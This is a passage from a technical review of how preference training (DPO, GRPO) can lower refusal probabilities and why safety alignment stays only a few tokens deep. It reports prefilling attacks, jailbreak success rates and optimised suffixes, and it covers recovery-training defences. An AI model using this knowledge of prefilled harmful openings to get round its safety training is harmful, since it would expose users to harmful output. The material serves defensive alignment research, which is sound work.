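A high score can mean that the model represents the two responses similarly or that the rejected response is longer. Hidden embeddings nearly always have positive inner products with each other, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. Razin and colleagues therefore filter with a version of the score that divides by the responses' lengths.

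They tested the score on two general preference datasets by training separately on groups of 512 pairs with low, medium or high scores. On one of them, UltraFeedback, the higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen responses lost, and in the lowest-scoring group the chosen responses became more likely. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor a comparison of only their last hidden embeddings predicted displacement.

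On the unsafe prompts, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more made refusals fall again. Adding ordinary training on the chosen response also raised refusals, but by less. DPO on human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models caused no displacement either.

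Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer usually had lower CHES scores than pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers. A developer with a reliable judge could therefore avoid most of the problem by discarding pairs whose answers are both refusals or both compliant, without computing any embeddings. CHES would still help with mixed pairs whose answers resemble each other. For example, a reply such as "I can't recommend this, but the usual method is" begins like a refusal and then complies, and penalising it could also make genuine refusals with the same opening less likely.

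Razin and colleagues don't claim that preference training usually has this result, and DPO has improved many models. The largest model they tested had 8 billion parameters.

### Low probability, similarity and gradient entanglement

Researchers have offered three overlapping explanations for unwanted shifts in probability. Ren and Sutherland attribute them mainly to penalising text that already has a low probability under the model, while Razin and colleagues attribute them mainly to responses with similar representations. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, attribute them to gradient entanglement, which means that an update meant for one response also changes the other.

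Let g_c be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters, and g_r the same for the rejected response. After one small DPO step,

Δ log p(chosen) ≈ C(|g_c|² − g_c · g_r)

Δ log p(rejected) ≈ C(g_c · g_r − |g_r|²)

where C is positive and includes the learning rate and the push weight. The gap between the two always grows or stays the same, but either response can move the wrong way:

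| Condition | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| g_c · g_r is below both squared lengths | rises | falls |
| g_c · g_r lies above \|g_c\|² and below \|g_r\|² | falls | falls faster |
| g_c · g_r lies above \|g_r\|² and below \|g_c\|² | rises faster | rises |

The last row is alarming for safety because the harmful response becomes more likely while the training loss improves. On a dataset of summaries, Yuan and colleagues saw the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses sometimes rise together and sometimes fall together. The gradient for the rejected response was often larger than the gradient for the chosen one, which makes a joint fall more likely.

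Low probability helps to explain why. The chosen response's probability falls when the cosine of the angle between g_c and g_r exceeds |g_c|/|g_r|. In the earlier comparison of a confidently predicted chosen token with a very unlikely rejected one, the chosen token's logit gradient was at most 0.014 times as long as the rejected token's. If the rest of the network scales both gradients equally, any cosine above 0.014 is enough. A confident refusal paired with a very unlikely harmful reply can therefore lose probability even if their gradients point in only slightly similar directions.

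Similarity enters through the angle. For the final layer alone, the inner product g_c · g_r is a sum over every pair of positions, one from each response, of

((e_y − p) · (e_y′ − p′)) × (h · h′)

where the primes mark the position in the rejected response. The first factor depends on the model's probabilities and the second on its hidden embeddings. Low probability acts through the first factor and similarity through the second, while gradient entanglement is the name for the total. CHES keeps only the second factor. Razin and colleagues' theorem includes coefficients that depend on the probabilities, but they found these mostly positive and set them all to one.

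The inner product of the gradients determines how a small step changes each response's probability, regardless of what made the inner product large, so gradient entanglement is not an alternative to the other two causes.

Low probability and similarity lead to different predictions about which text gains probability. Squeezing on a fixed network favours the most likely token, while in Razin and colleagues' analysis the token that gains depends on W_c − W_r. Their single-token results fit the second prediction better. Llama's "Yes" started at 0.99 and was also the chosen answer, so under the fixed-network formula for DPO it should have gained probability, but it fell to 0.03. The refusal experiment also fits the second prediction better, because both responses came from the model itself, which mostly refused, and squeezing alone would be expected to strengthen its most likely refusals.

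But neither experiment varied the probability of the rejected response while holding similarity constant. A researcher could do this by choosing pairs with the same length-adjusted CHES score, grouping them by the rejected response's log-probability per token, and training on each group separately. If the chosen responses lost more probability in the group with less probable rejected responses, low probability would be having an effect that the CHES score doesn't capture. The reverse test would hold the log-probability constant and vary the score. Both tests should count the responses judged to be refusals as well as measure log-probabilities, since a chosen refusal can lose probability to another refusal without any harm.

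The two explanations lead to conflicting predictions for the developer's pairs, where the model prefers the refusal and rarely writes the harmful reply. The two responses differ in meaning, so their similarity should be low and the refusal should keep its probability. But the rejected gradient is much longer than the chosen one, so even a little similarity could lower the refusal's probability. Computing g_c · g_r and the lengths of both gradients on a sample of pairs before training would show which prediction to trust for the first steps.

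## Choosing the negative examples: stored responses or the model's own samples

A developer can take negative examples from a file of stored replies or from replies that the model writes during training. Stored replies are available even if the model would rarely write them. But replies from red-teamers or other models often contain tokens to which the trained model assigns low probability, and penalizing each of those tokens can cause the squeezing effect. The model's own samples contain fewer such tokens, because the model picks each token in proportion to its probability. Still, if the model nearly always refuses, a harmful sample has to begin with a rare opening, and the developer first has to find one among many refusals.

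### How often sampling finds a harmful reply

If the model complies with probability q, the chance that N independent samples contain at least one harmful reply is

1 − (1 − q)^N

| Harmful rate q | Chance in 16 samples | Chance in 10,000 samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | nearly 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 15% | nearly 100% | 300 |
| 10^−4 | 0.16% | 63% | 30,000 |
| 10^−6 | 0.0016% | 1% | 3 million |

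If a model gives harmful replies to a prompt at a rate of 10^−4, a developer who draws 16 replies to that prompt at each step will wait about 625 steps for a harmful one. Most of the studies below draw only eight replies per prompt.

The judge's mistakes do more harm here than in measurement, because the developer trains the model on the replies the judge flags. If the judge wrongly flags harmless replies about as often as the model complies, about half of the flagged replies are harmless, and many of those will be refusals. Using these refusals as negative examples would train the model away from refusing, so a person should read each flagged reply before the developer trains on it.

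### The average push and the push from one sample

Reinforcement learning methods of this kind follow the policy gradient, the gradient of the expected reward. For a prompt x and a reward r(y), the expected reward is V = Σ_y p(y | x) r(y). Since ∇p = p∇log p, its gradient is

∇V = Σ_y p(y | x) r(y) ∇log p(y | x)

The factor p(y | x) weights each response's contribution by its own probability. Suppose a harmful reply earns −1 and any other reply earns 0. Then V = −q, and

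∇V = −q × (the average of ∇log p(y | x) over harmful replies)

At q = 10^−4, the expected gradient is one ten-thousandth of the gradient from a typical harmful reply. Gradient ascent on a stored reply leaves out the factor q, so it can produce a large gradient even for text that the model almost never writes.

In an actual run, the push comes in a few large updates separated by long gaps. With 16 samples per batch, 99.84% of batches contain no harmful reply and give no push. The rest nearly always contain exactly one, and its gradient has a weight of 1/16 in the batch average. The long-run average is therefore 0.0016 × 1/16 = 10^−4, which agrees with the formula.

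GRPO, the group-based method from the squeezing section, makes those updates larger. It calculates each reply's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the reply's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, then multiplies the gradient of the reply's log-probability by that advantage. In a group of 16, if 15 harmless replies earn 1 and one harmful reply earns 0, the harmful reply's advantage is −√15, or about −3.9, and each harmless reply's is about +0.26. If all 16 replies are harmless, every advantage is zero. Averaged over many groups, GRPO's effect on the rare reply is about four times as large as the plain policy gradient's, but still tiny.

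Sampling from the model doesn't prevent squeezing at the first token. The 16 advantages add up to zero, so the p terms in the logit update cancel there, as they do for a DPO pair. But the refusals' first tokens are also sampled from the model, so rewarding them raises likely refusal tokens more than unlikely ones. On average, the group's combined push on the first token therefore has the same direction, −(e_y − p), as gradient ascent on "Sure" alone. After "Sure", the model's own samples work better than a stored reply because, if every continuation is harmful, the pushes on sampled continuations cancel out over many samples.

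GRPO also limits how far one sample can move the model. When a developer uses the same sample for several updates, the push on a penalised token stops once its probability has fallen by a chosen fraction. Suppose each harmful reply the developer samples lowers the probability of "Sure" by that fraction, set here at 20%. If the probability starts at 1 in 10,000, three harmful replies would roughly halve it, and finding them would take about 38,000 samples. Ten would lower it to about 1 in 100,000 and take about 330,000 samples, because harmful replies become rarer after each one. A developer can reuse a stored reply without waiting for a new one, but then nothing stops the training once the behaviour is rare enough.

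### When rewards barely vary

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a more general version of this result before GRPO was in wide use. For one prompt, the length of the expected gradient is at most

6Lγσ^(2/3)

where L is the length of the reply, γ measures how sensitive the logits are to the model's parameters, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's replies. If nearly all replies earn the same reward, the gradient is small, even when that reward is poor. For the harmful replies above, σ is about 0.01 and σ^(2/3) about 0.05. The bound is loose here, since the exact gradient shrinks in proportion to q.

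The experiments used two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. Three of the datasets contained many prompts whose rewards were poor and hardly varied, and reinforcement learning did little to improve them. The Adam optimiser didn't solve the problem, because the other prompts' gradients still dominated each batch. Raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and rewarding more varied output didn't solve it either.

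A short round of ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning worked better, because it made good outputs common enough for the model to sample. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them. For rare harmful replies, this would mean training the model to comply with harmful requests. Rewording the request is safer. Angell and colleagues estimated that a dangerous rewording can make a very rare reply common, so a developer could collect on-policy harmful replies to that rewording from a few samples. The developer would then have to check that training on the rewording also lowers the rate of harmful replies to the original request.

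GRPO, a later method, still has this problem in a different form. It divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, so a group with one unusually rewarded reply produces a large update. If every reply in the group gets the same reward, there is no update.

In 2024, Tajwar and colleagues studied when it helps to train a model on its own samples and to use negative gradients. They compared training methods on simple problems with a known reward, on synthetic language tasks and on two preference datasets. Both techniques helped most when the starting model rarely wrote the best responses, and combining them helped further. When the model already favoured the best responses, ordinary training on fixed data could work well without either technique.

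A chat model that nearly always refuses already favours the best response, so these results suggest that neither technique would raise its average reward by much. The results don't show whether either technique would make harmful replies even rarer, because that change would be far too small to show up in a comparison of average rewards. In the example above, cutting the harmful rate from 10^−4 to 10^−6 changes the average reward by about 0.0001.

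### Wrong answers that resemble right ones

More recent work on negative gradients mostly concerns reasoning and search, where wrong answers are common. A recurring problem is that penalizing wrong answers also lowers the probability of right ones.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how training on a question changes the probability of its right answers. They sampled eight answers to each mathematics question from three open models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each question, they made a single GRPO update, recorded the change in the log-probability of the right answers, and reset the model. The right answers barely gained probability on many questions and lost it on some, which they call lazy likelihood displacement. Since GRPO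 trains on fresh samples from the model, old samples or text from another source can't be the cause.

When they trained only on the right answers, without the penalties, those answers gained far more probability on most questions. On the questions where the right answers had gained least under GRPO, the penalised answers were often nearly right, or right but in the wrong format. The penalties were still useful over a full training run. The one model they trained both ways averaged 41.1% on five mathematics tests with the penalties and 39.8% without them.

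Their remedy weakens the penalty only on the tokens that do the most damage. For each token in a wrong answer, they compare its prediction error and hidden embedding with those of every token in the right answers. This is the inner product of gradients from the previous section, computed token by token for the final layer. Tokens with high scores tend to belong to correct steps in the wrong answer. Removing the penalty on these tokens raised the right answers' log-probabilities on every question shown, and by more than removing it from the same number of random tokens.

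In full training runs, the remedy raised the average test score in all five comparisons, but only by 0.8 to 2.4 points, and the tests were small. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, essentially all of the gain came from one competition test, where the score rose from 35% to 47.5%. Each problem on that test is worth 2.5 points, so the difference is five problems.

The damage is worse in search agents. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained open models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. In the run they describe in most detail, the probability of correct responses stayed flat at first while the reward rose, then fell slowly between about steps 60 and 120 as the reward kept rising. After that, the probability dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed.

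They name two causes. Wrong responses with low probability produce large prediction errors, which increase their influence on the update. When a wrong response has hidden embeddings similar to those of a right one, the update also lowers the right one's probability. Searching makes both problems worse. By step 140, about 60% of wrong responses began with a search that found the same documents as a correct response, so penalizing those responses also penalized a good search query. The retrieved documents are also text that the model didn't write, and the more of them its context contained, the less probable its own next words became.

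The experiment doesn't separate the two causes, because both grew stronger during training. The collapse differs from squeezing on a fixed network. Entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, rose sharply before the collapse, whereas squeezing concentrates probability on the top token.

Deng, Li and colleagues add a penalty for lost probability on responses with average or better rewards. It applies only when a whole step, such as one search query, has become less likely, and only to the tokens that lost probability. With a penalty weight of 0.01, training collapsed at about training step 220 instead of step 200. With a weight of 0.2, training remained stable for at least 500 steps.

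The average score over seven question-answering tests rose from 0.350 with GRPO to 0.480 with the new term for the 7-billion-parameter base model, and from 0.396 to 0.483 for its instruction-tuned version. But the new term may not explain the whole difference, because Deng, Li and colleagues allowed three rounds of searching and took the GRPO scores from an earlier project that allowed up to four. The training curves are stronger evidence that the term helps, because all four models collapsed without it and none did with it.

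### Rare tokens dominate the update

A caught harmful reply can also have an outsized effect on the rest of the batch. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves that the imbalance described earlier for DPO, between rare and confidently predicted tokens, holds at every layer. The size of a token's gradient lies between two bounds proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability.

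In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model learning logic puzzles, an update using only tokens with probabilities below 0.25 changed the model in nearly the same way as an update using all tokens. It even moved the tokens above 0.75 further than an update using only those tokens did. The full update pushed up every token above 0.75 in good answers, but slightly fewer than half of them became more likely.

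One of the two remedies multiplies each token's advantage by αp + (1 − α), where p is the token's probability and α is a setting between 0 and 1. The other updates the model on low-probability tokens first and then on the rest. On the puzzles, they improved a 3-billion-parameter model's result by 36% and 39%, respectively, over plain GRPO. On mathematics, the reweighting raised average scores by only 1.0 to 1.3 points.

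The reweighting works against a developer who wants to suppress a harmful opening. At α = 0.3, it would cut the push on "Sure" to 70% of full strength, while a later token with a probability of one half would keep 85%. The reweighting would make more sense for odd wording deep inside a stored reply, where pushing hard on a rare token does little to reduce compliance.

The imbalance is probably greater in safety training than in these puzzles. When a group contains one harmful reply and 15 confident refusals, the token "Sure" in the harmful reply has a near-maximal gradient and an advantage of −3.9, while most of the refusals' tokens have near-zero gradients. One sample could determine most of what the model learns from that prompt.

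### Lost variety

Training a model on its own samples can also make its outputs less varied. In *Anchored Policy Optimization*, Wang and colleagues describe a loop in which a valid solution method becomes less likely, the model samples it less often, and training then has fewer chances to reward it. They trained three open models with GRPO and with their own method, APO. When the model makes an error, APO lowers the probability of the sampled token and raises the combined probability of the starting model's eight most likely tokens, excluding the sampled one.

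The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests. With many attempts, a problem counts as solved if at least one answer is right out of 16 or 256, depending on the test.

| Model | Attempts | Before training | GRPO | APO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | one | 18.8 | 25.1 | 25.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | many | 55.1 | 43.8 | 47.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | one | 22.4 | 42.7 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | many | 71.9 | 70.6 | 73.4 |
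| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | one | 27.7 | 48.7 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | many | 77.0 | 76.6 | 78.1 |

GRPO greatly reduced the range of problems that the Llama model could solve with many attempts, but hardly changed it for the Qwen models. Penalties for wrong answers may not be the main cause, because rewards for right answers also narrow the distribution. Wang and colleagues also tried Zhu and colleagues' approach, which puts more emphasis on wrong answers, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It scored 77.4 with many attempts, slightly better than GRPO. If penalties caused most of the narrowing, we would expect it to score lower than GRPO.

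Huo and colleagues found that the effect depended on model size. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models on three amounts of data and tested each on five sets of competition problems, with 128 attempts per problem. GRPO lowered the score in 11 of 15 comparisons for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and raised it in all 15 for the 7-billion-parameter model. They suggest that the smaller model starts with a more peaked distribution, which GRPO then sharpens.

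Huo and colleagues' method, SPS, alternates GRPO with short phases of training on the model's own earlier answers, favoring unlikely ones. On this measure, SPS beat GRPO in ten comparisons and tied in five for the smaller model. For the larger model, it won six, lost six and tied three. These results don't support their claim that SPS consistently beats every other method they tried.

Neither APO nor SPS suits harmful replies without changes. After "Sure", the starting model's eight most likely tokens probably all continue the harmful answer, so APO would make other harmful wordings more likely. SPS favours unlikely answers, including wrong ones, and in safety training those would include the rare harmful replies. A developer could use either method in the same run on harmless prompts, where variety is worth keeping.

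### What carries over to harmful replies

These experiments tested reasoning and search, not safety. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, wrong answers were common, and a right answer often shared most of its steps with a wrong one. The sizes of the gains and losses are therefore a poor guide to what would happen to a chat model that complies with harmful requests once in 10,000 attempts.

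The arithmetic of sampling and advantages carries over, because it depends only on how often the behaviour occurs. The bound on a single token's gradient also carries over. The damage from similar answers should be smaller when a plain refusal is paired with plain compliance. It could return if the model reasons before it answers, since a harmful reply and a refusal might then share a long and sensible analysis of the request. A developer can test for this with Deng, Ren and colleagues' method, by making one update on a harmful reply it has caught, measuring how the log-probabilities of several sampled refusals change, and resetting the model.

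### Choosing by the measured rate

The rate of harmful completions on the training prompts, measured before training, is the best guide to which source to use. The cut-offs below assume that the developer can draw about 30,000 samples per prompt, and they would be lower if the developer could draw more.

When more than about 1% of the model's replies are harmful, its own samples are the better choice. A group of 16 samples will contain a harmful reply at least 15% of the time, and the examples stay current as the model changes.

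When the probability q of a harmful reply is between 10^−4 and 1%, most small groups of samples contain no harmful reply to train against. The developer can instead draw about 3/q replies to each prompt at once, have a person confirm which are harmful, and train against those for a few updates before sampling again. Dangerous rewordings of the request will usually produce more harmful replies for the same effort.

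Below 10^−4, stored replies are the only practical source. The token-by-token profile from the measurement section helps to identify the most suitable ones, which have low probability only at the harmful opening. If a reply also has many improbable words later, the developer can keep the opening and have the model write the rest, which brings most of the text back on-policy.

A successful run can cross these boundaries as the rate falls. The developer should therefore save all the harmful replies the model produces during training and reuse them once fresh samples run out, after recomputing their profiles under the current model.

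## Training the model to recover after a harmful opening

To produce a harmful reply, the model has to write a harmful opening and then continue it. The developer can train the model to abandon the reply after such an opening. If the model opens with "Sure" 8 times in 10,000 and always continues, training it to abandon 95% of those replies would cut the harmful rate to 4 in 100,000, even if it still opened with "Sure" just as often.

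This training also helps when a user writes the first words of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. A low probability of opening with "Sure" gives no protection in that case, because the user supplies the word. Anyone who runs an open model can prefill its replies, and some commercial interfaces have allowed it too.

### Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared two open chat models, from the Llama-2 and Gemma families, with their base models. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions. At each token of these answers, they used KL divergence to measure how far the chat model's next-token probabilities were from the base model's. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

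The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model already continues a refusal once it has the opening words, so a model can pass ordinary safety tests when training has taught it only to begin with a refusal.

The same tendency makes the model less safe when the opening is harmful. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered harmfully 42.1% of the time when its response began with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when it began with the first 40. Late refusals are also rare in larger models. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) reports that, across 800 jailbreak queries to Llama-3-70B-Instruct, refusal words appeared within the first five tokens of 441 replies and later in only 2.

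Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. Human writers don't naturally write replies that begin a harmful answer and then refuse, and in reinforcement learning, a model that already refuses harmful requests rarely samples a harmful opening. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) still describes deep alignment, meaning safe behaviour that persists beyond the first tokens, as an open challenge, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) calls current models' safety training shallow.

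### Young's analysis of the gradient

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers a mathematical explanation. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) It starts from the expected harm of a reply, given the tokens so far:

h_t = E[Harm(y) | y_1, …, y_t]

Harm(y) scores a finished reply from 0 to 1, and the average covers all the ways in which the model might finish it. A new token can raise or lower this expectation, but the average change is zero, because the previous value already allowed for every possible next token. Young uses this property to split the gradient of the expected harm by position. Position t contributes

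E[Cov(h_t, ∇log P(y_t | y_<t))]

The covariance is over the possible tokens at position t, and the outer average is over the texts that the model might have written before it. The covariance is zero if every next token leads to the same expected harm. Otherwise it is generally nonzero, and training shifts probability towards the safer tokens. Young defines the harm horizon as the number of tokens it takes to settle the harm score, and proves that positions beyond it contribute nothing to the gradient.

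The covariance for a token's logit is p(h − h̄), where p is the token's probability, h is the expected harm after it and h̄ is the average expected harm at that position. Suppose replies opening with "Sure" are always harmful and all others are harmless. The gradient on the logit of "Sure" is then about 0.0008. At the token after "Sure", every continuation is harmful, so h equals h̄ and the gradient is exactly zero.

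Suppose that one of the tokens that can follow "Sure" turns the response back to a refusal and has a probability of 0.1. Within that context, the token's logit has a gradient of 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = −0.09, so minimising harm would make the token more likely. But the model reaches that context only 8 times in 10,000, so averaging over contexts shrinks the gradient to about −0.00007.

An on-policy objective can therefore fail to train recovery for either of two reasons. If the completion already counts as harmful whatever comes next, the gradient is zero however often the model samples that context. The gradient is also tiny if a refusal is still possible but the model rarely samples the context. Both differ from the fading of the unlikelihood loss, which occurs when the harmful tokens themselves are improbable in context. Here, the harmful tokens after "Sure" may each have a probability of one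 half.

Young measures a position's influence by its harm information, which reflects both reasons because it averages over texts that the model writes. The harm information of all positions adds up to the variance of the harm score.

### Where the theorem applies

The theorem concerns expected harm over the model's own samples. Young also applies it to DPO, but DPO on stored pairs applies a gradient to every token of the rejected response, including those after the harm is settled. Gradient ascent on a stored reply does the same. However, both methods directly lower the probability of only one particular continuation. This may make another harmful continuation more likely or, as in the earlier squeezing example, make a refusal less likely.

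The gradient is exactly zero only if the opening also settles the harm completely. Softmax gives every token some probability, so a real model can always turn back. Young covers this case with a bound under which the gradient shrinks as the harm information does. How close the harm is to settled varies by model. Llama-2-7B-Chat still gave a harmless reply 43% of the time after 40 harmful tokens. Unless it always recovered on some prompts and never on others, the outcome was far from settled, and the rarity of the context better explains the weak signal. Qwen-3-8B looks much closer to Young's case. It answered harmfully 96.1% of the time when Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) supplied harmful openings in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*.

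Young's main result about the trained model is that it stays close to the base model at late positions. This result assumes that each position has its own parameters, but a transformer uses the same parameters at every position. In an appendix, Young drops this assumption and finds that training on early tokens also changes the model at late positions. Young calls these changes irrelevant to safety because they have zero covariance with harm. But the proof assumes that late tokens can't affect harm, which makes the covariance zero for any change. The proof therefore doesn't rule out that learning to refuse at the first token also makes refusals more likely after "Sure".

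The appendix suggests a good test, which is to compare how likely a chat model and its base model are to produce refusal tokens after a harmful opening. Young predicts almost no difference but reports no experiments.

### Confident predictions and late positions

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give another reason why training is weak at late tokens. Once a reply has begun as a refusal, the base model can predict most of the rest, so e_y − p is small. They prove that if the base model gives each late token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its next-token probabilities there is at most C√(2ε), where C is a bound on how sensitive the logits are to the parameters. They extend the argument to ordinary training on refusals and to DPO.

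Lyu and colleagues also measured these probabilities on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions. They describe values around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text and present the measurement as support for a softer version of their assumption. At 0.5, though, √(2ε) equals 1, so the bound implies no reduction, and the gradient on the target token's logit is still half its maximum. The effect is probably real, but much weaker than it would be under the near-certainty the theorem assumes.

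Bach and colleagues instead attribute the weakness to position, arguing that late tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilutes their gradients, while early tokens influence every later prediction. But the training loss has a separate term for each token, and teacher forcing supplies the correct text before it, so a late position doesn't by itself weaken a term. Confident predictions explain an experiment by Qi and colleagues at least as well as position does. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful answers and found the largest gradients at the first few tokens, where the loss was also highest. Six updates raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

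Ordinary training on refusals contains no responses that begin with a harmful opening, so no loss term covers what the model writes after one. Neither explanation accounts for this gap.

The causes call for different remedies:

| Why the gradient is small | Objectives affected | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| The penalised token is unlikely | Unlikelihood | A push weight that doesn't shrink with the token's probability |
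| The model seldom reaches the context | Training on the model's own samples | Supplying the harmful opening |
| Every likely continuation is equally harmful | Expected harm over the model's own samples | Training directly on a refusal |
| The model already predicts the target | Ordinary training and DPO | A target that is unlikely in that context |

*From Shallow to Deep* (2026) examines the model's activations instead of gradients. Using these activations, a simple classifier could distinguish harmful requests from safe ones before the reply began, but after a compliant opening its accuracy fell to slightly above chance. The classifier was trained only on activations from the start, so the model may still represent the difference later in another form.

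### Examples that begin badly and end safely

Qi and colleagues' remedy is to put the missing context into the training data. Each of their recovery examples has a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r. The loss is

−log p(r | x, h_≤k)

The harmful opening is only context, so the model doesn't learn to write it. A refusal is unlikely after a harmful opening, so the gradient on the refusal's first token is close to its maximum. The probability this token gains comes mostly from the most likely token, which here continues the harmful answer. In the earlier squeezing example, the model continued the harmful answer with probability 0.60 and switched to a refusal with probability 0.30. One unit step of ordinary training on the refusal token changes these probabilities to 0.32 and 0.59.

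They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples. Half the time k was zero, which makes an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise k was a random number from 1 to 100. To preserve the model's other behaviour, they mixed in harmless instructions paired with the original model's answers. The table shows how often the model answered harmfully.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
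| 40 harmful tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied sampling settings, first prompt set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, second prompt set | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Optimised suffix added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The trained model also diverged more from the base model at later tokens, so the training did affect its predictions there. It became slightly less useful. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. It remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

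Lyu and colleagues repeated this training with a fixed opening of 50 harmful tokens. They also trained a control model on the same refusals without the harmful openings. The figures are again the share of harmful answers.

| Harmful tokens supplied in the test | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, refusals only | 75.3% | 80.4% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, recovery examples | 3.8% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 20.9% |
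| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, recovery examples | 1.3% | 4.2% | 20.6% | 29.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, recovery examples | 7.1% | 13.5% | 22.0% | 22.6% |

In the control, extra training on plain refusals left the model highly vulnerable, which shows that the benefit comes from including the harmful context. But the model recovers less reliably after longer openings. For Llama-3.1, the harmful rate jumps between 50 and 75 tokens, just past the length used in training. Training on openings of random length should help, although no experiment here compares this directly with using a fixed length.

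*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* adds a second loss to recovery examples, which trains the single token "sorry" at every position of the harmful answer:

−Σ_t log p("sorry" | x, h_<t)

A 200-token answer then gives the model 200 chances to learn to turn back instead of one. The training used 3,000 harmful instructions and 60,000 ordinary ones, on models with up to 70 billion parameters. On Llama-3-70B-Instruct, it reduced the average success rate of six jailbreak methods from 34.9% to 2.2%. The model's average score on three usefulness tests fell from 89.3 to 87.0. In a separate comparison on the 70-billion-parameter base model, a jailbreak that presents the request as text to complete succeeded 4.0% of the time after this training, and 25.0% of the time after training with Qi and colleagues' recovery examples.

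### A penalty for failing to recover

Young proposes adding a recovery penalty to the usual objective. At each position of a supplied harmful text, it charges

μγ^(t−1) × (1 − P(R | y_<t))

where R is a set of tokens that begin a refusal, μ sets the strength of the penalty and γ, at most 1, makes it weaker at later positions. The objective also charges for KL divergence from the base model. Beyond the harm horizon, the best trade-off between the two has a simple form. If the base model starts to recover with probability p_0, the optimal probability P* satisfies

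log(P*/(1 − P*)) = log(p_0/(1 − p_0)) + μγ^(t−1)

So the penalty adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of recovery. If the base model recovers with a probability of one in a million, its log-odds are about −13.8, and the penalty at that position has to reach 13.8 to raise the probability to one half.

Young warns that such a large shift also produces a large KL divergence, in this case about 6.2 nats at that position. But the KL term weights a context by how often the model reaches it, while the developer can supply harmful openings as often as they like. As Young notes in an appendix, this makes the penalty on harmful completions effectively stronger in rare contexts. The more likely practical drawback is that, because parameters are shared, the model also begins to break off harmless replies.

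The formula describes where training should end up, but getting there could take very long. The penalty is linear in P(R), so its gradient on the logit of a recovery token is proportional to P(R)(1 − P(R)). When P(R) is one in a million and the penalty strength is 13.8, the gradient starts at only about 0.00001. The gradient of the unlikelihood loss nearly vanishes for the same reason. A logarithmic loss such as −log P(R) is more practical for a model that rarely recovers, because its gradient is close to 1 when P(R) is small. The "sorry" loss has this form, with a single recovery token and no weakening at later positions.

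### Penalising tokens that the base model prefers

Bach and colleagues use a different method to train late positions. They look for "base-favored" tokens, which the base model finds more likely than the chat model does, and take them as signs of incomplete safety training. With Llama-3 models, they counted about 45 such tokens at early positions after harmful prompts and openings and 35 at later positions, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most of the tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words.

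These tokens may not show incomplete learning. Whenever two models' probabilities differ, some tokens must be more likely under the base model, and later training has already made those tokens less likely. Bach and colleagues also report that such tokens became more frequent after their method was applied. They present this as confirmation that the penalty works, but the count should have fallen if it measured incomplete learning.

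Their method penalises the squared logits of the 100 most base-favored tokens at each position of a harmful answer. It also trains the model to match a teacher with the logits

1.2 × (chat model's logits) − 0.2 × (base model's logits)

which exaggerates whatever separates the chat model from the base model. The squared penalty is an odd choice, because adding a constant to all the logits changes the penalty without changing any probability, and a token with a negative logit gets pushed up. The results are good all the same. The table gives the share of harmful answers after a supplied opening, and the score on MMLU, the general knowledge test.

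| Model | Harmful, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% → 0.5% | 45.0 → 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% → 14.8% | 68.0 → 68.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% → 44.3% | 71.8 → 71.8 |
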